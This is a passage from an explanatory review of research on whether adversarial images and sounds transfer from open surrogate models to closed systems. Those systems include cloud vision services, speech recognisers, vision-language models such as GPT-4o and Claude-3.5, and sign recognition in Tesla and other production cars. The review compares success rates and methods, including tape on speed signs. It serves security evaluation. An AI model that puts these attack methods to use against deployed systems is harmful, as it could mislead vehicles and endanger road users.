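| Baidu Cloud | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

The first two columns of figures are averages over all settings with surrogates from the ResNet family, so they show what an attacker could expect after picking one of those settings at random. Aliyun has more matches than misclassifications because a response can contain both the right label and the wrong one. Mao and colleagues ask readers not to rank the services by these numbers, which depend on ten classes, hand-made label lists and thresholds that were not the same for every service. The order also changes with the measure. Aliyun had the fewest misclassifications but nearly the most matches. The order changed again with the portraits,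 where Baidu's service most often mistook altered pictures of men for women and Aliyun most often mistook women for men.

In a regression, the choice of service accounted for about 65% of the variation in misclassification, and the attack algorithm for another 24%. The surrogate's depth, pretraining and training data together accounted for about 1%. On the portraits, the service mattered less but was still one of the two largest factors.

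### Laboratory findings that failed to hold

Some findings from open networks did not hold for these services. Demontis and colleagues had found that simpler surrogates usually transfer better. For photographs of objects, Mao and colleagues found no difference between ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers. Among VGG networks, the one with 16 layers did about 8 points better than both shallower and deeper versions. These results don't directly contradict Demontis and colleagues, who did not measure complexity by layers. But the number of layers is what a tester can look up when choosing a surrogate, and it was a poor predictor of how well attacks transferred.

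Mao and colleagues found no surrogate architecture that was consistently best, although an earlier study had identified VGG networks as the surrogates whose attacks transfer to everything. Pretraining made the surrogates about 5% more accurate, but on photographs it lowered the misclassification rate by about 2 points and raised the matching rate by about 2 points. Both rates should have risen if a more accurate surrogate were simply more like the target. Similarly, Mamede and colleagues found that for deepfake detectors, the best kind of similarity between surrogate and target depended on the attack.

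One laboratory finding that did hold is that simple attacks transfer better than refined ones. An attack that takes a single step along the surrogate's gradient caused about 7 points more misclassification than the version that takes many steps. Mao and colleagues suspect that the many-step attack relies too heavily on details of the surrogate.

The random patterns in the table make it harder to attribute these errors to weaknesses that networks share. The researchers made the patterns by moving every pixel up or down at random by 10% of the brightness range, redrawing up to 1,000 times until one fooled the surrogate. They used no gradient, yet the patterns beat many of the gradient attacks under the same limit. Across all the attacks, the correlation between misclassification and the total size of the change was above 0.8. Some of the pictures may have been too degraded to recognise, but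 the experiment doesn't show how many, because the patterns were selected for fooling a surrogate and so aren't plain noise.

### Why speech recognisers are harder targets

Attacks on speech recognition, which usually aim to make the system write down a sentence of the attacker's choice, have transferred much less often. *The Faults in our ASRs* (2020), a survey of attacks on automatic speech recognition (ASR), reports that patterns tuned on one recogniser are unlikely to work on another, even if both have the same architecture, settings, random seed and training data. It attributes this to the graphics processors used for training, whose calculations vary slightly from run to run and so give the two networks different decision boundaries. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) cites a similar failure between copies of the DeepSpeech2 recogniser that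 differed only in their random seed. Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, found limited transfer between two recognisers of different designs.

The processors can't be the whole explanation, because developers train image networks on them too, and attacks on image networks do transfer. In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022) identified six features of speech systems that affect whether attacks transfer. Two are the type of input and whether the system first condenses the sound into a standard summary of its frequencies. A third is the use of a recurrent network, which carries information from one moment to the next. The others are the type of output, the size of the vocabulary and the length of the sequence.

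Longer phrases are less likely to transfer in full. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack has to produce a 20-character phrase, and each character independently has a 90% chance of carrying over to the target. The whole phrase then carries over only 12% of the time, whereas an attack on an image classifier needs to change just one label.

*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) questions whether differences between recognisers are the main obstacle. It argues that the failed patterns may have been fitted too closely to one recogniser, and that a more robust pattern would transfer better. Its example is CommanderSong, an attack tuned to survive random noise, which carried over from the open Kaldi recogniser to iFlytek's commercial one. *The Faults in our ASRs* instead attributes this success to a shared model, because iFlytek was probably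 running a fine-tuned version of the same Kaldi model. One case can't decide between these explanations, but CommanderSong failed on DeepSpeech, which has no such link to Kaldi, and it should have worked there too if robustness to noise were enough.

The early failures also don't show that transfer attacks fail on newer systems. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) reports targeted attacks that do transfer to recognisers pretrained on unlabelled speech, which is now common. *TransferBreaker* (2026) still described transfer in speech recognition as underexplored and highly dependent on architecture, and noted that earlier tests had left out large modern recognisers such as Whisper-large-v3-turbo.

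Another type, the signal-processing attack, transfers well even among older recognisers because it exploits the early stages that clean up the sound and extract its features, which are much alike from one product to the next. According to *The Faults in our ASRs*, such attacks need fewer than 15 queries and have worked on more commercial systems than any other type. They can make a recogniser transcribe speech wrongly, but nobody had yet used them to insert a chosen sentence into a recording that still sounded clean.

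### Services that answer questions about pictures

Newer services take a picture and a question and reply in words. Their providers keep the networks closed, but attackers can tune a picture on an open network that links images to text, then check whether the service still recognises or describes it correctly.

*Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) compares eight attack methods on two closed models and one open one. The researchers asked each model two questions about every picture: whether it was a photo of the true object (yes or no), and what the main object was. The table gives the range of success rates across the eight methods.

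| Target | Yes-or-no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL (open) | 80–89% | 69–79% |
| Claude-3.5 | 49–59% | 66–79% |
| GPT-4o | 38–51% | 51–67% |

These rates are much higher than those Mao and colleagues measured, but the attacks are newer and the scoring is different, so the comparison doesn't show that newer services are weaker. The wording of the question alone changes the results a lot. Claude-3.5 looks far more robust than Qwen2-VL on the yes-or-no question, but the two are about equal on the open question. A yes-or-no question gives away the correct answer, which may help some models more than others.

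The order of the two closed models isn't stable either. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) reports tests in which both models captioned pictures tuned on an open model called ALBEF. The comparison method succeeded more often on GPT-4o (58.70%) than on Claude-3.5 (52.71%), but the paper's improved method did about equally well on both (67.46% and 67.71%). A separate program scored how well each caption fitted its picture, and the researchers averaged the results over a range of cut-offs, so the percentages are not shares of captions that a person would call wrong.

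As on Clarifai, causing any error is easier than causing a particular one. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports success rates on open models of 63.99% for untargeted attacks and 29.54% for targeted ones. In its tests on closed models, the paper's own method, which combines several kinds of surrogate, transferred best. It attributes an older method's poor transfer to reliance on a single lightweight surrogate.

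GPT-4o and Claude-3.5 date from 2024, and their makers have since replaced them several times. Each name also covers more than one release. The rates therefore apply to the versions tested and may not hold for the services people use now.

### What changes when the target is a car

At the pace of the parking-structure tests, showing one car the 36,000 pictures from the object test would take 75 days of nonstop testing. Many online providers charge for each query, but the price is low enough for researchers to vary one factor at a time and measure its effect. A few dozen passes in a car are too few to separate the effects of surrogate, algorithm and product in this way.

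A service also receives the exact pixel values the attacker computed, whereas a car's camera films a printed sign through air and glass. In a similar comparison for speech, between digital files and loudspeakers, *The Faults in our ASRs* found that only a few of the attacks that sound clean to a listener still worked when played through the air, and those had a limited range and were sensitive to background noise. An image attack is therefore likely to succeed less often when printed than when sent as a digital file.

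Many services return confidence scores, which let a tester detect partial effects that a car's dashboard doesn't show. But results from a car are easier to judge, because the car recognizes a small, fixed set of signs and the tester can write down before the drive exactly which icon should appear and when.

Providers can also change a service without telling anyone. Mao and colleagues note that Amazon says its service keeps learning from new data, so a tester who repeats an attack a month later may face a different network. A car's software normally stays the same between updates, so the tester can record the version and complete every pass in a series on it, although the result may no longer apply after the next update.

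Because of these differences, none of the percentages can be used to estimate results for a car, but some of the trends behind them probably carry over. On the cloud services, the choice of product mattered far more than the details of the surrogate. If cars differ as much as those services did, a tester with a limited budget would learn more from a second car than from a third version of the same surrogate. The success of random patterns suggests adding a control sign printed with an untuned pattern of the same size and contrast as the attack, to show how many misses come from damage to the sign alone.

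The iFlytek case is the most relevant to transfer between car models. If shared ancestry explains it, an attack can transfer between two products derived from the same network even though it fails on unrelated ones. Two cars from different makers could likewise fail together if the makers bought their sign recognition from the same supplier. Finding the same failure in both cars would then be evidence about only one recognition system.

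## What have tests on a single production car shown?

Tests on production cars are much smaller than tests on cloud services. They typically cover one or two vehicles, one or two kinds of sign and a few dozen patterns at most. Between 2019 and 2023, at least four groups reported that altered or artificial signs had fooled a production car. But the groups counted different events as success, and in two of the four cases the sign behind the main result did not really come from a transfer attack.

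### Signs screened on a television

In 2019, Morgulis and colleagues at the automotive security unit of the supplier Harman ran what they believed was the first successful test of this kind. Before the test, they estimated that less than 5% of patterns would carry over to an unknown classifier, partly because each one also had to survive enlargement, printing, and varying light and camera angles.

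Their surrogates were two classifiers that read 98% and 98.5% of ordinary German speed-limit signs correctly. The second-stage classifier, which stood in for the car during the television screening, had a different architecture and read 99.6% correctly. The researchers filmed every candidate from a range of distances and angles, and filmed the unaltered sign from the same positions. A candidate's score was

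score = (views where the classifier read the plain sign correctly and the altered one wrongly) ÷ (views where it read the plain sign correctly).

A sign that the classifier misread in 24 of 25 usable views would score 0.96. Dividing by the usable views keeps the classifier's ordinary mistakes at steep angles from counting as successes. The researchers kept only candidates that scored above 0.9, then chose by hand which ones to print, favouring high scores but including both faint and obvious alterations.

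Morgulis and colleagues set up the printed signs among ordinary ones on a test track in the Negev desert and drove the car several laps at 30 to 70 km/h over several hours. The car showed the correct limit, showed the wrong limit the attacker had intended, showed nothing, or stopped recognising signs for about a minute. The researchers counted the intended wrong limit and the temporary loss of sign recognition as successful attacks. They counted a blank display as a failure, reasoning that ignoring a doctored sign is a legitimate way to deal with it.

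About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those that did worked on almost every lap. The result therefore depended mostly on the sign, not on luck during a particular pass, so the number of signs tested matters more than the number of laps. The paper's text gives neither number.

The screening probably accounts for much of the 40% success rate, so that rate doesn't show that the researchers had been too pessimistic. Only about 100 of the 1,500 candidates, or 7%, passed the television stage. If 40% of those would have worked on the car, that is less than 3% of the original batch. The true share could be higher, because some rejected candidates might have worked, or lower, because the researchers printed the best of those that passed.

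The car's specific misreadings are stronger evidence for transfer than the percentage. When the car misread a sign, it showed the limit that Morgulis and colleagues had chosen while tuning on their own classifier, whereas random damage would presumably produce other wrong limits as well. The freezes are harder to interpret, because the researchers could not have predicted them from their classifier and could not find the cause without access to the car's system.

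### From stickers to a strip of tape

The best-known car test comes from the security company McAfee, which described 18 months of work in *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). Its researchers began with a classifier that read signs through a webcam, and found stickers that made it mistake a STOP sign for an "Added Lane" sign. They said they moved on to speed limit signs because cars did not yet act on STOP signs. In McAfee's published lab examples, the classifier read an altered 35 mph sign as 45, and one of these attacks also worked on three well-known open networks. Stickers in random places did not fool the classifier, so the errors came from how the stickers were tuned, not just from clutter on the sign.

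The researchers then tried stickers on two Teslas from 2016, a Model S and a Model X. Both had a camera system with the EyeQ3 chip from Mobileye, a company that supplies driver-assistance cameras to many carmakers. The stickers worked almost at once, but the Model X read the sign as 85, not 45. The stickers on the car may have differed from those in the published lab examples. If the researchers were still aiming for 45, the attack carried over to the car but caused a different error from the intended one, as often happened on Clarifai.

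Next they removed stickers to see when the effect would stop. The car still read the sign as 85 with only one piece of black tape, about two inches long, on the first digit. The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit* (2020) reports that the researchers tested a Model X 125 times over four days with several versions of the altered sign. The car read 85 in 25 of the 43 tests that used the tape version, or 58%.

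McAfee also tested how the misreading affected the car's controls, which Morgulis and colleagues had not done. In these Teslas, a driver could double-tap a lever to set the cruise control to the speed limit the camera had read. When the camera had misread the sign, this set the false limit as the target speed every time. In the demonstration, the car accelerated and the driver braked at about 50 mph. Beene (2020), in *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*, reported that the effect required a particular sequence of driver actions around the sign. The 58% is therefore only the rate of misreading. Ordinary drivers must end up speeding less often than that, but the test did not measure how often.

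### Is the tape result still transfer?

The stickers are a transfer attack, because McAfee developed them on an open classifier and then tried them on a closed product. McAfee arrived at the tape by changing the sign and watching the car's display, so the tape is instead a small query attack that started from a transferred pattern.

The tape also seems to have had little to do with the surrogate. McAfee says that the four original stickers were in the only places that could confuse the webcam classifier, which suggests that one strip of tape would not have fooled it. A sign that fools the target but not the surrogate can't be exploiting a weakness they share. The surrogate helped the researchers start looking, but they might have found the tape by trying arbitrary changes to speed-limit signs in front of the car.

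McAfee presented its car tests as a trial of what it called the black box theory, which holds that attacks on open systems will carry over to closed ones if the relevant features are similar enough. The theory is hard to refute because McAfee offered no way to measure that similarity in advance, so a failed attack could always mean that the features weren't similar enough.

### Could the sign have misled a person?

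A Mobileye spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company did not consider the result an adversarial attack because stickers on traffic signs "can confuse a human eye". MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* reported Mobileye's suggestion that a person would also read the sign as 85. Mobileye added that it had designed the system to support human drivers, not for autonomous driving.

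The objection has some force, because people should still be able to read an adversarial example correctly, and the tape changes the shape of a digit. McAfee had already said that many people who saw the sign did not realise anyone had altered it. That doesn't show they read it correctly, because someone who took the sign for an ordinary 85 wouldn't notice an alteration either. Showing drivers the sign for a second or two at road distances and asking them for the number could settle the dispute, but McAfee's post describes no such experiment.

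If Mobileye is right, the tape result is a misreading of an ambiguous sign. That is still a safety problem, because a human driver has other clues to the limit and would probably doubt an 85 on a road where 35 is normal. But a 3 that looks like an 8 could confuse any system that reads digits, whatever network it uses. In that case, the same mistake in a second car would not be evidence that weaknesses transfer from a surrogate.

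### The next generation of camera

McAfee also tested a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera, which did not appear to be susceptible. McAfee called this testing "very limited" and did not say how many passes it made. Mobileye had told McAfee that recent versions dealt with the problem.

The new camera was probably less susceptible to this tape than the old one. If it had misread the tape 58% of the time and each pass were independent, four passes would have had about a 97% chance of producing at least one misreading. However, so few passes could easily miss an error rate of 5% or 10%. The result is also weak evidence about other patterns, because McAfee had shaped the tape by trial and error on the EyeQ3, and its post describes no comparable search on the newer camera.

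Press coverage went beyond McAfee's findings on both how well newer cameras resist the attack and how many cars it could affect. MIT Technology Review wrote that several new versions of the camera had withstood this attack in preliminary testing, whereas McAfee's post mentions one vehicle. The Register wrote that the EyeQ3 was in over 40 million vehicles, including cars from Cadillac, Nissan, Audi and Volvo. McAfee gives that figure for vehicles with Mobileye's camera system, without limiting it to that chip. Even cars with an EyeQ3 may handle its output differently, and McAfee demonstrated the acceleration only on Teslas with a particular cruise-control function.

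According to MIT Technology Review, Tesla acknowledged the findings but said it would not fix the flaw in its older generation of hardware, which owners could not upgrade to the newer one. A result on one hardware version can therefore still apply to cars with that hardware long after it has stopped applying to new cars from the same supplier.

### When a blank display counts as success

*Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes a more conventional transfer attack, which later papers call FTE. The researchers used a YOLO v5 detector trained on Chinese road signs as the surrogate and targeted the traffic sign recognition (TSR) system of an unnamed 2021 vehicle. That system recognised only speed limits, so they built their attacks around a 40 km/h sign.

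Tests of the surrogate used more than 1,000 video clips, containing over 100,000 frames, recorded with phone cameras in sun, under cloud and at night. In footage from a moving vehicle, the hiding attack succeeded in 96% of 824 frames. An untargeted misclassification attack succeeded in 90% of 525 frames, and the targeted version in 93% of 645. The appearing attack succeeded least often, in 60% of 630 frames.

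The researchers also tried the patterns on four other open detectors. Hiding and untargeted misclassification transferred best, while the appearing and targeted attacks almost failed on two of the detectors. According to the paper, this is because hiding only has to erase a sign's features, whereas an appearing or targeted attack has to imitate those of another sign, and the imitation is more likely to depend on the particular detector. The researchers tested only hiding and untargeted misclassification on the car.

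The car normally displayed a speed limit after passing the sign. It did not display 40 for either of the two altered signs, and the researchers concluded that both attacks had fooled it. They provide pictures of the display but no success rate over repeated runs. Without that rate, a reader can't tell whether a pattern works every time or the car missed the sign once, which can also happen with an ordinary sign.

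The results on the car also don't distinguish between the two attacks. Untargeted misclassification is supposed to make the system see a different sign, but the study reported only that the correct limit did not appear. The detector may have missed the sign, or it may have reported a wrong limit that later software discarded. The study counted a blank display as a success, while Morgulis and colleagues would have counted it as a failure. Either choice is defensible, because a driver who sees no limit has lost some help but has not received false information. However, the success in this study and the 40% in the earlier one therefore measure different things.

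The paper describes the transfer to the vehicle as satisfactory. Wang, Xie and colleagues later tried the attack on four cars and did not reproduce the result.

### Signs made without a surrogate

In *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models*, Sato, Yue and colleagues (2023) generated stop signs with text-to-image diffusion models, which make pictures from a written description, and did not tune anything on a surrogate. They asked for signs without some of the features people rely on, such as the red colour, the octagonal shape or the word "STOP". Open detectors still recognised many of the results as stop signs. The researchers printed 11 pictures and showed them to a Tesla Model 3, which identified eight (73%) as stop signs.

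This is an appearing attack on a closed product, but not a transfer attack, because the pictures were made without gradients or feedback from another detector. The result is still relevant to transfer. Sato and colleagues attribute the effect to the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described. In this explanation, the generator has learned from photographs which subtle cues go with a stop sign, and it reproduces them even when it leaves out the obvious ones. A detector trained on similar photographs then responds to those cues. If so, the Tesla's network shares features with public models that Tesla had no part in training.

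The result counts as an attack only if people don't see a stop sign in the pictures. Sato and colleagues asked 82 people whether they did, and only 7% of the answers for signs with altered wording were "yes", while detectors recognised 88% of such signs. The baseline was low, since people said "yes" to photographs of real stop signs only 65% of the time. The diffusion pictures in the survey all came from one generator, DeepFloyd IF. According to the paper's supplement, the one DeepFloyd IF picture in the car test failed, and all eight successes came from other generators, so we can't tell from the survey how people would have read the signs that fooled the car. Two of the eight came from a plain request for a stop sign, with nothing removed. Sato and colleagues say that these two don't look like stop signs, but if drivers disagreed, the car would have identified them correctly.

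Later work gives some reason for doubt. In a 2025 survey by Ma and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier study, 68% of participants identified signs made by this method as genuine traffic signs. The method's attack success rate was only 15.3% in their own evaluation, although that did not use the same Tesla test. *MAGIC* (2024) also mentions practical obstacles to deploying the method in the real world.

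Ma and colleagues combined the two approaches by using an open detector as a surrogate to steer a diffusion model as it generated the picture. They argue that patterns tuned pixel by pixel fit the surrogate too closely, and that more natural pictures transfer better. They report a 97% success rate against the commercial TSR systems of two vehicle brands, using two types of sign in different positions. If each brand had the same number of trials, each brand's rate was at least 94%. Theirs is the strongest transfer result of the group and the only one that spans two brands, although the two may share a supplier.

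### What one success establishes

| Test | Surrogate | Car | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgulis and colleagues | Two sign classifiers | One, unnamed | The intended wrong limit, or a freeze | About 40% of printed signs |
| McAfee, tape | None for the tape itself | 2016 Tesla Model X | 35 read as 85 | 25 of 43 tests |
| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* | YOLO v5 | One 2021 vehicle, unnamed | The correct limit did not appear | Success with two attacks, no rate |
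| Sato and colleagues | None | Tesla Model 3 | A printed picture read as a stop sign | 8 of 11 pictures |
| Ma and colleagues | Open detector | Two brands | A false sign reported | 97% |

Averaging the last column would make no sense because the rates count different things (signs, passes and pictures). Also, the researchers often chose patterns because those patterns had already worked well elsewhere. That is a sensible way to look for a failure, but a rate measured on selected patterns is not an estimate of how often a new pattern would work, even on the same car.

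One repeatable success can still refute a claim that something is impossible. Morgulis and colleagues note that some researchers had concluded that physical attacks were not feasible and posed no threat, because it is hard to make patterns that keep working as distance and angle change. A printed sign that misleads one production car on nearly every lap disproves the general form of that conclusion, no matter how many candidates failed first.

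Beyond this, the successful attack shows only that a sign of that kind can cause that error in that car, with that hardware and software, under the test conditions. The result may not hold for other cars of the same brand. In 2020, McAfee observed that the newest Teslas did not appear to recognise traffic signs at all, so the tape result would not have carried over to them. Three years later, Sato and colleagues published their test of a Tesla Model 3 that recognised stop signs. The tape result gave no basis for predicting how that car would react to a stop sign or to the kind of sign used in the tape test.

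## What happened when the same attacks were tried on four car models?

Tests on single cars could not show whether a sign that fools one car would also fool another. In a study they presented at a security conference in February 2025, Wang and colleagues rebuilt three published hiding attacks, printed the altered signs, and drove four cars from different brands past them. Of the 30 combinations they tried, two worked, both on the same function of the same car.

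### Three attacks, two surrogates

Wang and colleagues chose the attacks that seemed most likely to succeed. They found six earlier studies in which printed stickers or posters had hidden real road signs from detectors or created false ones. They used the three in which a hiding attack tuned on one detector had also worked on another.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) described RP2 (Robust Physical Perturbations) in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. It uses stickers on a STOP sign, tuned to lower the highest STOP-sign probability that the detector outputs anywhere in the picture. SIB, from *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018), also uses stickers to hide STOP signs from detectors. Its inventors noticed that detectors are harder to fool when a sign stands outdoors on a pole, so they tuned their patterns on pictures of such signs. FTE, from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous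 Vehicles*, had kept an unnamed car from displaying a 40 km/h limit.

Wang and colleagues tuned each attack separately on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave six pairs of attack and surrogate. They made two versions of each pair, one for a STOP sign and one for a 25 mph speed limit sign, which is common near homes and schools. Both surrogates detected ordinary signs well. YOLO v5 scored 0.831 and Faster R-CNN 0.871 on mean average precision, a standard measure of detection quality with a maximum of 1.

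### Four cars, five functions

The researchers borrowed or rented four cars from model years 2023 and 2024, which they called C1 to C4. C1 recognised STOP signs but not speed limits, C3 and C4 recognised speed limits but not STOP signs, and C2 recognised both. This gave the researchers five functions to attack. They tested six attack-surrogate pairs on each function, for a total of 30 combinations. They made three drives past altered signs for each combination and three past ordinary signs for each function, or 90 and 15 drives in total.

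All the drives took place at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure, on sunny afternoons between 1 and 4 pm. The researchers used a light meter to check that the brightness stayed between 25,000 and 30,000 lux, because light strongly affects how well a printed pattern works. They put up the signs only for the test, so no map could have contained them. Otherwise, an attack could have appeared to fail because the car took the right speed limit from a stored map without reading the sign.

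Wang and colleagues counted a hiding attack on a STOP sign as successful if the car did not display the sign before passing it, and an attack on a speed limit sign as successful if the limit did not appear on the display as the car passed. The table shows how many of the three drives were successful attacks.

| Attack | Surrogate | C1, STOP | C2, STOP | C2, 25 mph | C3, 25 mph | C4, 25 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
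| None (ordinary sign) | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RP2 | YOLO v5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RP2 | Faster R-CNN | 0 | **3** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SIB | YOLO v5 | 0 | **3** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SIB | Faster R-CNN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FTE | YOLO v5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FTE | Faster R-CNN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every combination of attack and car model either worked on all three drives or never worked. Morgulis and colleagues had seen much the same on their test track, where a sign that fooled the car did so on almost every lap. But with only three drives, a pattern that works half the time would fail on all of them in one case out of eight. Three failures are therefore good evidence that an attack isn't reliable, but weaker evidence that it never works.

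The cleanest comparison in the table is between C1 and C2, which were tested on the same six altered STOP signs under similar conditions. Two of the signs disappeared from C2's display every time but never from C1's, even though C1 was the only one of the four cars that showed no spatial memorisation in a separate test. The difference must come from the cars themselves, for example the camera, the network or the display software.

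### What the 6.67% is a percentage of

Wang and colleagues report an overall success rate of 6.67%, or two successes in 30 combinations. A slightly different selection of attacks and cars would have changed this rate a lot. Both successes were against C2's STOP function, which was tested in six combinations. The rate for C2 as a whole was two in 12, or 17%, and for the other cars it was zero in 18.

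Many of the combinations also went beyond what the original studies had shown. The RP2 study by Eykholt and colleagues and the SIB study had demonstrated sign hiding on STOP signs, and the FTE study had used a speed limit sign. Only 14 of the 30 combinations pair an attack with its original type of sign. Eight of these are RP2 or SIB on STOP signs, and they include both successes, a rate of 25%. The other six are FTE on speed limit signs, and none of them worked.

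An attacker would probably care less about the average than about whether any available pattern works on a given car. At the pace of these tests, someone trying to defeat C2's STOP function could have tried all six patterns once in about 20 minutes and found two that worked. They would have found none that worked on the other four functions. By this count, the attacks defeated one of the five functions and one of the four cars.

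The choice of surrogate mattered, but neither was better overall. RP2 worked on C2 only when tuned on Faster R-CNN, and SIB only when tuned on YOLO v5. Trying both attacks with one surrogate would have revealed one success, but a tester who tried only one attack with one surrogate might have found none and concluded that C2 was safe.

The SIB result also reverses the order in the original study. In *Seeing isn't Believing*, hiding patterns tuned on Faster R-CNN fooled other detectors in about 71% of outdoor video frames on average, and patterns tuned on YOLO v3 in only about 21%. On C2, the Faster R-CNN version failed and the YOLO version worked. (The YOLO versions differ, so this isn't an exact comparison.)

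### Why the published rates were so much higher

Wang and colleagues compare their result with the transfer rates from the three original papers, which they give as 18.9% for RP2, 46.1% for SIB and 89.8% for FTE. The average is 51.6%, almost eight times the rate on the cars. FTE, which had the highest published rate, did not work on any of the cars.

For the published figures, the researchers filmed an altered sign, ran the video through an open detector, and calculated the percentage of frames in which the detector missed the sign. The 6.67% is the percentage of combinations in which the sign stayed off the display for a whole drive. Because a car may display a sign that its detector caught in only a few frames, missing the sign in 50% of frames does not predict success on 50% of drives.

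The three published figures are not comparable with one another either.

| | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published transfer rate | 18.9% | 46.1% | 89.8% |
| Sign | STOP | STOP | 40 km/h |
| Surrogate | YOLO v2 | YOLO v3 or Faster R-CNN | YOLO v5 |
| Target detectors | One | Four for each surrogate | Four |
| Confidence below which a sign counts as missed | 80% | 50% | 25% |
| Rate measured by Wang and colleagues on six open detectors | 42.6% | 38.9% | 35.7% |
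| Combinations that worked on the cars | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

RP2's 18.9% success rate comes from a few seconds of outdoor video, in which stickers fooled a single detector in 47 of 249 frames. The same stickers fooled that detector in 58.9% of frames indoors. Eykholt and colleagues also printed a version that covered the whole sign, which fooled the detector in 40.2% of frames outdoors. Wang and colleagues used the outdoor sticker figure, which is the closest match to their own test but also the lowest of the four results.

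SIB's 46.1% equals the average of eight outdoor rates, one for each of four target detectors with each of two surrogates. Those rates ranged from about 9% to 78%, so the average describes none of them well.

FTE's 89.8% is an average across four detectors, and the test conditions favoured transfer. The researchers had trained all four on the same Chinese road-sign pictures as the surrogate, and they filmed the sign from straight ahead. As Ilyas and colleagues argued, networks that learn from similar data tend to rely on the same fragile features. A carmaker presumably trains on its own pictures, so the 89.8% is weak evidence of how well the attack would work on a commercial system.

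The confidence threshold for counting a sign as detected also affects the success rate. If a detector reports a STOP sign with 60% confidence, the sign counts as missed under RP2's rule but detected under FTE's. FTE's threshold was the hardest of the three for an attack to beat, so it can't explain FTE's high success rate.

Later in the study, Wang and colleagues tested all three attacks in the same way. They printed altered STOP signs, filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres, and ran the videos through six open detectors. The differences between the attacks almost disappeared, and RP2 scored highest and FTE lowest, the opposite of the published order. FTE's failure on the cars is therefore much less surprising, since its published lead seems to have come mostly from the original test conditions.

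The appearing attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* (SIB) transferred much better in its original test than in a later one. In the original test, a printed poster tuned on YOLO v3 made three other detectors report a false STOP sign in 47% to 56% of outdoor frames. Ma and colleagues later took appearing patterns supplied by SIB's inventors and pasted them digitally into 1,000 street and everyday scenes. The success rate was 98.6% on YOLO v3 but mostly below 5% on seven other detectors. Ma and colleagues didn't have to rebuild the attack, so the gap must come from the test conditions and the choice of target detectors.

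### Did FTE's earlier success on a car fail to replicate?

*Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* reported that its attacks worked on a production car, but Wang and colleagues saw no effect on any of their four models. They take this as evidence that the earlier result does not generalise. They also confirmed with the original researchers that they had tried each attack on that car only once, which the earlier paper does not mention.

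The new test differed from the original, though. The original sign showed a Chinese 40 km/h limit, while the new one showed an American 25 mph limit. The surrogate models were trained on different images, and the cars were different. The unnamed car in the first test may have missed the sign by chance, or it may have been vulnerable to that sign. To find out, someone would have to drive the original car past the original sign again, ideally alternating with an ordinary one. For now, the two studies show that FTE's reported success did not carry over to three other speed-limit systems.

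### Rebuilding attacks without the original code

Wang and colleagues had to rebuild all three attacks without the original code, so their versions may differ from the published ones. To check, they measured how often each rebuilt attack fooled the detector it was tuned on, using the same surrogate and distances as the original paper.

| Attack | Published white-box rate | Rebuilt white-box rate |
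|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 63.5% | 60.5% |
| SIB | 60.5% | 84.5% |
| FTE | 98.8% | 98.7% |

The reproduced RP2 and FTE attacks performed close to their original results. SIB worked much better than its inventors had reported, which Wang and colleagues attribute to differences in settings and in the pictures used for tuning. The stronger attack makes the failures on C1, C3 and C4 more convincing, but it also makes the success on C2 harder to attribute to SIB as published, which might not have been strong enough to work.

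A matching white-box rate is only a partial check, because two patterns can fool their own surrogate equally often and still transfer differently. The check also covers only the original set-up, but the car test used new surrogates and, in more than half of the combinations, a different type of sign.

When Wang and colleagues later used FTE to hide a STOP sign from its own surrogate at distances up to 30 metres, it succeeded in only 47.5% of frames on average, and in just 3.1% between 15 and 20 metres. An attack that rarely works on its own surrogate at that distance has little chance against an unknown system, so FTE's failure on the STOP functions of C1 and C2 points to a weak pattern more than to resistant cars. The failures on the three speed-limit functions are stronger evidence of resistance, because FTE was designed for speed-limit signs.

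### Why did C2 miss the STOP signs?

Wang and colleagues conclude that some commercial systems can be much more vulnerable to transfer attacks than the open detectors used in research. C2 missed the sign on every drive with two patterns, even though the attacks that produced them had published transfer rates below 50%.

The conclusion is probably right about these two patterns, although those percentages can't be compared directly because one is a share of drives and the other a share of frames. C2 could keep a STOP sign in memory after detecting it for one second, so each pattern had to prevent detection during almost the whole approach, which is harder than fooling a detector in most frames.

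It is less clear that the tuning caused the misses, because the researchers did not try an untuned sticker of the same size. On C2, though, RP2 worked when tuned on Faster R-CNN and failed when tuned on YOLO v5. If both versions covered the same part of the sign, as the method suggests, then covering that part was not enough, and the printed pattern caused the difference in results.

The researchers offer two possible reasons for C2's weakness and describe both as speculation. The maker may have set the car to ignore low-confidence detections to reduce false alarms. This stricter threshold would also make real signs easier to hide, because the attacker would not need to lower the confidence as much. The second possible reason is that carmakers take a long time to bring new network designs into production, so a recent car may contain an older and weaker detector.

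A strict threshold should make C2 harder to fool with false STOP signs than a car with a lenient one, whereas an outdated detector might be easy to fool into either missing real signs or seeing false ones. Wang and colleagues tried only sign-hiding attacks on the cars, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

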